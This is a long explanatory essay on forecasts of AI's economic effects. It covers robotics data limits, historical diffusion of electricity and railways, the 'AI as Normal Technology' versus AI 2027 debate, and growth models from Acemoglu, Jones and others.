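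Data collection has recently grown faster than that. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, contains about 2,000 hours, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Physical Intelligence had its 10,000 hours by late 2024. Growth at this pace could not continue for long without enormous spending, because eight hours of remote control yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). His forecast there is far more moderate than his calculation. He says robot surgeons and butlers will not arrive in two, five "or even 10 years", which would be compatible with a doubling every year.

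### Three ways to close it

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, and it has already made robots much better at walking. Robots trained in simulation can climb stairs and do backflips in the real world. Simulation works much less well for robot hands, because small errors in simulated friction and deformation produce movements that look correct in the simulator but fail on real objects.

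Robots can also collect data while they work. Waymo and Ambi sell services that are already good enough to use, and they improve their machines with the data they record. Both combine learned models with older engineering methods that calculate movements from geometry and physics, and Goldberg recommends this combination for other robots. He has a commercial interest in this advice. Brooks, whose current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, likewise has one in doubting humanoids. Most existing robots are poor sources of data, however. For example, a welding arm that repeats one movement for ten years records little that would help a robot learn to load a dishwasher.

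The third approach is to train one model on data from many kinds of machine, so that a new robot does not have to be trained from scratch. Open X-Embodiment covers 22 types of robot, and Levine's company wants a model that could control any robot for any task. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, researchers at Google DeepMind compared such models to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Two years earlier, one of them had compared them to GPT-2, which was of little practical use. The newer comparison implies that the models can produce impressive demonstrations but make too many errors for most valuable work.

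*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* combines all three. Its target is two trillion useful pieces of data, which would take one robot about 70,000 years to collect, allowing for wasted time. A fleet of 1,000 varied robots would take 70 years. If simulation and human video each multiply the value of the robot data by ten, the time falls to 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Both factors of ten are guesses, and they assume that the sources provide different information. If the difficult part is contact between a gripper and an object, simulation and video may both omit it, and collection would still take about 70 years unless the fleet grows.

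### Robots and driverless taxis in 2026

The robots in wide use are specialised. A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and factories had more than four million fixed robot arms in 2023. Engineers can automate physical work where they can narrow the task or rearrange the workplace around the machine. The sceptics' argument is about general-purpose robots that would take over a person's job without such changes.

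Driverless taxis are the most advanced robots in public spaces. Waymo planned to expand from five US cities to ten during 2026, and Brooks expected it to succeed. In May, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars were involved in hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco. Brooks counts Amazon's Zoox as Waymo's only American competitor, because Tesla's taxis still had safety staff in the car or following behind.

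Humanoids are much further from ordinary use. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, by Ticong, summarises a Stanford report in which robots failed at 88 percent of household tasks. The report also found that manufacturers mostly described future milestones and offered little verified operating data. According to Brooks, manufacturers' plans for home robots at the start of 2026 relied on remote operators. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. That forecast is compatible with Brooks's prediction, because a cheap robot can learn new tasks and still have clumsy hands.

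Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of specialists and superforecasters, included a round on robotics before its spring 2026 survey. In the panel's first round, in 2025, participants had already forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be driverless. That share was 0.27 percent in late 2024. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent, which requires the share to triple each year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, assumed that it would double each year and arrived at 2.2 percent for 2027 and 17.3 percent for 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he attributes the difference to the experts' expectation that deployment would keep pace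 with AI. He gave more weight to manufacturing and to rules that vary by city.

Waymo has grown from three cities to five and plans to reach ten, which is close to Mayland's rate. But trips can grow faster than the number of cities if each city gets more cars, so the experts could still be right about 2027.

### AI without a body

Brooks applies the lessons of robotics to office work too. He sees replacing office staff with language models and replacing manual workers with humanoids as versions of the same fantasy, and expects both to take decades. But most of his reasons for doubting humanoids do not apply to software, which needs no sense of touch and cannot fall over. Its training data already existed, and a company can copy a finished program at almost no cost. The contrast can appear within a single occupation, such as science. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* points out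 that AI can read a field's literature in an afternoon and design new molecules, while robots struggle to handle a pipette.

Reliability is the exception. An AI agent that writes a program may need a person to check the program, much as a Waymo needs someone to confirm that a traffic light has failed, and this labour can go unseen in a demonstration. Roboticists have long experience of the gap between a working demonstration and a product. Their experience is a good reason to ask how often people intervene in the work of AI agents, but answering that question requires measuring the agents themselves.

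Brooks's expertise has limits, as his own forecasts illustrate. He correctly expected a major new development in AI from 2023, but he did not foresee that it would be language models, and their success astonished him. He once declined to predict the price of Bitcoin because he had no experience in the subject. The same caution would apply to mathematics, where Moravec's paradox implies that problems very hard for people may be easier for machines. Mayland allowed for this when he gave AI a 40 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, about twice the panel's median. But the biggest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis's statement in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one.

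Slow progress in robotics is therefore weak evidence against early AGI if the definition covers only work at a computer, as the panel's does. It is much stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do all human labour.

Better software could shorten some of the physical delays. One update can improve every robot already in service, as Waymo's did after the power cut, and models that learn from fewer demonstrations would narrow the data gap. But factories would still have to build the machines. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and note that billions of people do such work. Bank of America expects annual humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a constant growth rate, manufacturers would ship about 2.4 million in total over those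 years, or roughly one for every thousand manual workers. A software breakthrough would attract money for more factories, but those would take time to build and would need a supply of motors, gears and sensors.

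## Historians of technology: how fast inventions spread and change societies

Historians of technology study delays in the spread of inventions, like the time factories would need to build enough robots, and they find that many delays persist long after the machines are on sale. They choose past technologies that resemble a new one, trace each from invention to ordinary use and its effects on society, and ask which parts of that path the new technology is likely to repeat. The answer depends heavily on which technologies they choose. Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect decades of adjustment, while someone who compares it with the smartphone will expect a few years.

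### Why electric factories took forty years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that electricity had also been slow to show up in them. Edison's lightbulb dates from 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon afterwards. Yet Buteau reports in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. The factory share did not reach half until about 1920.

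In older factories, a large steam engine turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the motion to machines packed closely together. Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that the first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts, and that this changed little. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, so buildings became cheaper. Factories no longer needed stacked floors to keep the shafts short, so owners could build on a single level. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the rest.

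David argued that the delay occurred mainly because the old factories still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam plant would have lost money by demolishing it, so many waited until it wore out or until cheaper electricity justified a new building. Then, from 1919 to 1929, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital, grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David compared industries and tentatively attributed half of this acceleration to the spread of motors on individual machines. His evidence is a correlation, and industries that were already improving for other reasons may have bought more motors.

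A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval step is like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts. But the company can reorganise without waiting for a building to wear out, so one of the main causes of the forty-year delay is much weaker for office software.

### Measured lags and old machines

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They found that technologies arrived in a country an average of 45 years after they were invented. This adoption lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

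The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast for AI, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got a technology, while falling further behind in how intensively they used it.

Economic benefits seem to be arriving faster too. An article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025) compared computing with steam power and called computing's productivity gains "historically unprecedented in their speed and magnitude". Computers disappointed Solow because he expected immediate productivity gains, which steam had not provided either.

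In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that historians concentrate too much on inventions when they are new, although people mostly live with old technologies. The German army of the Second World War, for example, depended on horses for much of its transport, even though it is famous for its tanks and rockets. Edgerton also judges a technology's importance by how much better it is than the next best alternative. By that standard, the importance of an AI system that drafts contracts depends on how much it improves on the templates and search tools that lawyers already had.

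### Railway shares, internet shares and AI winters

A technology can keep spreading after the share prices of the companies behind it collapse. British investors put large sums into railway companies in the 1840s. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850, but over roughly the same period the network grew from about 2,000 miles of track to about 6,000. The technology-heavy American Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak, but the percentage of Americans using the internet rose throughout. A share price reflects what investors expect a particular company to earn. A technology can transform a society while competition passes most of the gains to customers, and track or cable stays in place after its first owner goes bankrupt.

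AI has also had crashes, but in these the technology itself had fallen short of its promoters' claims. Governments cut research funding in the 1970s, and companies lost interest in the late 1980s when "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, proved costly to maintain. No transformation followed these "AI winters" for decades, but a few researchers kept working on neural networks, which later became the basis of language models. Booms and collapses in enthusiasm are therefore both weak evidence of a technology's eventual importance.

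In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026), who studies technology and society, draws on Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's finding that only some new technologies attract a bubble. Vinsel thinks hype has a use because it persuades people to experiment, and they then keep what works for them and forget the rest.

In the present boom, American investment in AI reached $285.88 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) notes that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of that year's gains in American shares, and reports that a Stanford study found AI "is not yet paying its way". A crash would fit the railway precedent and would not show that AI had failed. But it could slow progress, because AI developers need new money for each larger training run, whereas finished railway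 track can carry trains even after share prices fall.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, used this kind of history to forecast AI's effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform the economy. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered that pace fast.

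Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a tool for legal research. The product has to be reliable, and a model that passes the bar exam may not be, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.
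3. Diffusion spreads the product. Individuals first have to learn when to trust it. Firms, courts and regulators then have to change their procedures, which usually requires many people to agree.

The stages also affect one another. For example, developers of self-driving cars could improve them only by driving them on real roads, adding a few more each year as the cars became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other consequential uses of AI to need the same slow learning from experience.

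Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they criticised readers who had come round to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Their thesis is hard to refute with benchmarks because it allows for rapid progress, so the best evidence for or against it is about how people use AI.

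### Does AI spread differently?

Critics expect faster diffusion for two main reasons. Software needs no new factories, and a company can deliver an improved model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. AI might also speed up its own adoption, because an agent can write the program that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and propose how to reorganise the work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes six claims in the essay, the first being that diffusion will be slow.

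Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. Curious people will try a free product at once, but ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

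Their first example also supports the other side. Use of extended reasoning rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use it, so one change to the product removed a barrier that had looked like slow human learning.

For 2026, Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three measures of business use:

| Source and date | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June | Nearly 90% | Survey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function; over a third work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion |
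| Ramp, September | 55.9% | American businesses in the records of Ramp, a spending platform, that paid for an AI product that month |
| US Census Bureau, to 3 May | 19.8% | American businesses, in a representative survey, that used AI in the previous two weeks |

The Census figure, which is the best guide to the whole economy, shows that about one in five American businesses was using AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power after two decades. But the survey counts a firm as a user if one employee consults a chatbot, while David's figure measures the share of factory power that came from electric motors.

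Hours of work are a fairer comparison. In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it was in use for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Even the upper figure is below electricity's share in 1899, but AI came that close in less than three years, while electricity took about twenty. The critics are therefore right that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, even by a measure that reflects depth of use.

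The financial gains are less clear. Only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents attributed any increase in their organisation's earnings to AI. Thompson observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment of radiologists was still rising, although Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them.

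Little evidence so far suggests that AI is accelerating its own adoption outside the software industry. If it were, use should have grown faster as agents improved during 2026. But MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported in September that American adoption had stalled, based on Microsoft's figures for 147 economies. Census Bureau data can't show whether adoption sped up, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and its earlier results are no longer comparable. The clearest exception is the AI companies themselves, where agents already write most of the code, but these firms have unusually skilled staff and few old procedures to replace.

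### Common ground with AI 2027

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps tried to find strong disagreements about the near future but failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then organised a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Narayanan and Kapoor signed it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team.

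Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all, but they disagree about how likely that is. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the world.

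They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, is unsolved; that AI should not control critical systems; and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up AI research.

Some of the shared forecasts about technology have already proved too cautious. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did something close to that in mathematics. Their expectation that people would still do most jobs has held up better. Kokotajlo's own record has the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

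Because both camps expect nearly the same world before strong AGI, another year of ordinary employment figures would do little to decide between them. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is a more useful test, though people could disagree about how many mistakes the assistant could make and still count as working.

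Narayanan made the case for historical comparison again in October 2026, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). A month later he and Kapoor helped to found STABL, a research organisation that studies what slows AI's effects on society. In its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast those effects arrive, but they now treat the obstacles as something to reduce. For example, they want to know whether clinical trials could be made quicker if AI designs drugs faster than the trials can test them.

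They also now pay more attention to AI that automates AI research. In 2025 they said they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would overcome obstacles in the outside world. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Is the dispute about history?

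Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how history works. Each side has to assume answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether technical progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or slow down. Fisher and Severini do not think science can prove any of the answers.

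Two past forecasts show that extrapolating from a curve can mislead, whatever its shape. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a "law of acceleration" from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a physicist who criticises such extrapolations, prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

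The argument explains why the same usage figures can reassure one reader and alarm another, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole dispute. An employer who can replace a department with software does not need to know whether the software is truly intelligent. The disagreement over whether developers can build strong AGI in a laboratory is technical, and events could settle it. Fisher and Severini, both political scientists, conclude that debates about AI need far more political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history, science and technology. That would give fields close to their own a larger role, but they also blame academics for long dismissing questions about the distant future.

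### When precedents stop applying

Paul Ohm, a law professor, argues in Jotwell that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. This is a sensible default because most such claims about past inventions were wrong. But applied without exception, it would rule out any break with the past. A careful historian in 1750 could have pointed to many centuries in which living standards had hardly risen, and would have failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution.

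Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, forecasters should be less certain of both high and low predictions of its impact, because an unfamiliar technology may fall short of expectations as easily as exceed them.

A precedent is useful only while its causes still operate, so each cause needs checking separately. Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity because their old plants still made money, power was expensive and few engineers knew how to design the new buildings. In every earlier case, people also had to do the redesigning, a constraint that strong AGI would remove. Other delays would remain, since patients in drug trials need time to respond to treatment and legislatures can take as long as they like.

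Historians can identify such a condition, but they cannot tell from their records when it will fail. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was more than a thousand times as powerful as any bomb used in war before it. Nothing in the history of explosives suggested a jump of that size, but physicists had seen the possibility by 1939 because they understood how much energy splitting an atom releases. No comparable theory exists for AI. Historians and economists could, however, measure how long firms take to reorganise their work after they buy an AI system. If that time fell from years to weeks over successive generations of models, electrification would no longer be a useful guide.

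## Economists: from automated tasks to growth

Economists have tried to calculate AI's effect on output directly instead of inferring it from an earlier invention. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published estimates that range from an extra 0.07 percent of growth a year to an extra 18 percent. The lowest comes from adding up savings on work that AI can already help with, and the highest from assuming that machines can do all work.

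### Adding up the savings

An economy's output comes from many tasks, such as checking an invoice or lifting a box. If AI makes a task cheaper, the same people and machines can produce more. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, for small savings, the gain in total factor productivity equals the percentage saving on the task multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If book-keeping accounts for 1 percent of the economy and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

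Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out his inputs:

1. Tasks worth 20 percent of GDP are "exposed", meaning that AI could in principle do them or help substantially.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, and 20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
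3. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of such a task. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost, so the overall saving is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%.
4. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got 6.8 percent, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Each of their inputs was at most three times his, but the formula multiplies the inputs together, so moderate differences in them produce a large difference in the result.

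Some evidence from 2026 supports Acemoglu's inputs and some contradicts them. *AI Economics* (2026) compares them with Anthropic's records of how people used its Claude models in late 2025. The tasks people brought to Claude covered 18 to 20 percent of the national wage bill, almost exactly Acemoglu's exposed share. But Claude cut a one-hour task to about six minutes, whereas the experiments from 2022 and 2023 that Acemoglu relied on had cut it to about 45. For the other inputs, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, offer assumptions about 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks and firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where it applies. Putting these figures into Acemoglu's formula gives the following results:

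| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 50% of tasks exposed, up from 20% | 1.7% |
| 60% of exposed tasks profitable to automate, up from 23% | 1.7% |
| 90% of labour cost saved, up from 27% | 2.2% |
| All three changes | about 14% |

The last row is rough, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small savings. The 90 percent saving is also probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a record of the conversation leaves out the time they later spend checking the answer. Still, the table shows that Acemoglu's low forecast depends less on how good AI is at each task than on how few tasks he expects it to take over. Even if AI did his 4.6 percent of tasks for nothing, productivity would rise by only 2.5 percent.

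Other estimates fall in between. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Anthropic estimated from its usage data that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, though adjustments reduced this to between 0.7 and 1.2.

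Acemoglu has kept to his forecast. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In a July essay, published in translation by the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), he expected AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He compared AI with speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate by 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

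By October Acemoglu acknowledged that AI models had "impressive capabilities" but suggested that developers were creating "distorted intelligence". He meant systems that pursue badly specified targets and malfunction more often as people demand more of them. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that a system could be both distorted and superintelligent. The growth forecast depends on whether such faults keep firms from using AI in important work, which Acemoglu's formula takes as an input.

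*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more fundamental objection that Acemoglu counts the savings from producing existing goods more cheaply but sets aside the possibility that AI will speed up research. Economists attribute most long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, so his figure could be accurate for production and still leave out AI's main effect.

### When AI does the research

Growth economists describe research with an equation for the growth rate of technology:

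g = c × L^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/φ is about one third for the American economy.

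Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 3. When technology doubles, the denominator grows by a factor of 2³ = 8, so keeping growth at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers. Rich countries have needed many more researchers to maintain roughly constant growth. In this model, long-run growth depends on the number of people available to do research, and a fixed population cannot sustain it.

If AI systems did research, the number of researchers, L, would be limited by computers, and firms can buy more computers as output grows. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider a case where AI takes over research while people still do the rest of the work. Doubling technology then roughly doubles output and therefore the number of AI researchers. But keeping technology growing at the same rate requires eight times as many, so growth still slows unless the population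 rises. With the population growing at 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

The result is very different if machines also do the work of production, because machines can then build more machines. Output is A × K^α, where K is the stock of capital, including the computers that run AI workers, and α measures how much output rises with capital. If firms invest a constant share of output, doubling technology eventually multiplies capital by 2^(1/(1−α)):

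- With α = 0.5, capital rises 4-fold. That is less than the required 8, so growth slows.
- With α = 0.67, capital rises 8-fold, and growth continues at a steady rate.
- With α = 0.9, capital rises 1,024-fold, so each advance pays for a faster one.

In general, growth accelerates if λ/φ + α is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for λ/φ in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), so α must exceed 0.68. In today's economy, α is about one third. But if machines could do all the work, only natural resources would limit production. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources at about 5 percent, which would make α about 0.95, well above 0.68.

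Taken literally, the equations then give infinite output at a finite date. Nobody expects that, but the result implies that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it. Erdil and Besiroglu define growth as explosive when world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They reviewed nine counterarguments and took regulation seriously, though they doubted that governments could hold back AI everywhere for long.

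The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects to such results because returns to scale slightly above or below the threshold lead to completely different futures, and because research has diminishing returns. But the models already include diminishing returns, and 0.95 is not close to 0.68. A better reason for doubt is that Bloom's team measured λ/φ for human researchers, and the ratio could be higher for AI, which can run many copies of the best researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of about 5 for computer chips and more than 1 for software. A value above 1 would make growth explosive even if only research were automated. But if experiments have to run one after another, extra researchers might add almost nothing.

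Forecasters have little confidence in any particular value. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about whether AI progress would run at three times its past rate for two years before 2029. The median probability was 20 percent among eight specialists and 8 percent among ten superforecasters. METR later found that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate. This suggests that AI is speeding up AI research to some extent, but the finding covers one company and one kind of research.

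### Bottlenecks and weak links

The models of explosive growth assume that machines can take over essentially all tasks. If some tasks still need people, growth is much slower.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements: a hospital with twice as many scanners but the same number of nurses cannot treat twice as many patients. Suppose that an economy has two equal groups of tasks and that σ is 0.5. Output Y then depends on the amounts X₁ and X₂ that each group produces:

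1/Y = ½ × 1/X₁ + ½ × 1/X₂

If each group produces 1 unit, Y is 1. Now suppose AI makes the first group, half of all tasks, infinitely productive while the inputs to each task stay fixed. The term 1/X₁ falls to zero, 1/Y becomes ½, and output only doubles, to 2. If the people released from the first group could do the other tasks equally well, X₂ would also double, but output would still reach only 4.

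The same thing happens within a single job. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. His best-known illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather, although nearly everything else worked. He also points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed near 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that someone who had known in 1970 how much computing power would increase might have expected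 most workers to become obsolete.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). They apply it to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
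|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which gives a gain of less than a fifth for cognitive work. The right-hand column shows how much the gain depends on σ, which economists have to infer from past production data.

The two economists then simulated the future. If machines improve relative to workers as fast as they have in American business generally, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people eventually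 become unnecessary or 3 percent of tasks always need them, so it would be hard to tell from economic statistics which future was coming.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists and AI developers to their different views on weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario the paper attributes to Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

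Bottlenecks also affect wages. While a few essential tasks still need people, those people are the scarcest input and their pay tends to rise. Once machines can do the last tasks, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise and then collapse, by about 85 percent according to Cunningham's summary. Trammell and Korinek think wages could rise or fall even under full automation, because people who are imperfect substitutes for machines could still earn more as machines become abundant. Customers may also prefer a human carer, athlete or priest.

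Jones adds that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its dangers, because growth requires nearly every link to improve, while an attacker needs to break only one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of AI that is superhuman at programming. Someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the AI raised growth much.

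### Productivity, jobs and investment in 2025 and 2026

Korinek and Jones, whose earlier work pointed to such different futures, are two of the five economists behind the 2026 scenarios. Their shared model makes it possible to compare forecasts with current data. The MIT calculator gives the productivity gains, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports the rest:

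| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | Yearly gain in total factor productivity | Extra GDP by 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.12 points | 1.6% | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 0.51 points | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 2.10 points | 32% | Nearly 12% |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were already adding 2.1 points a year, almost none of the growth would have come from anything else, which is unlikely. The data therefore don't yet fit the extreme scenario, although its gains could still come later in the decade. The data also can't show whether the modest scenario or Acemoglu's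 forecast is more accurate, because the 0.05-point difference between them is too small to detect among ordinary fluctuations.

Economists had a similar dispute over the 2025 figures. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Because the economy had kept growing despite weaker hiring, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that an AI "productivity take-off" had become visible. Torsten Slok, another economist, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Brynjolfsson's arithmetic shows that output per worker rose, but heavy investment or cautious hiring could also explain the rise.

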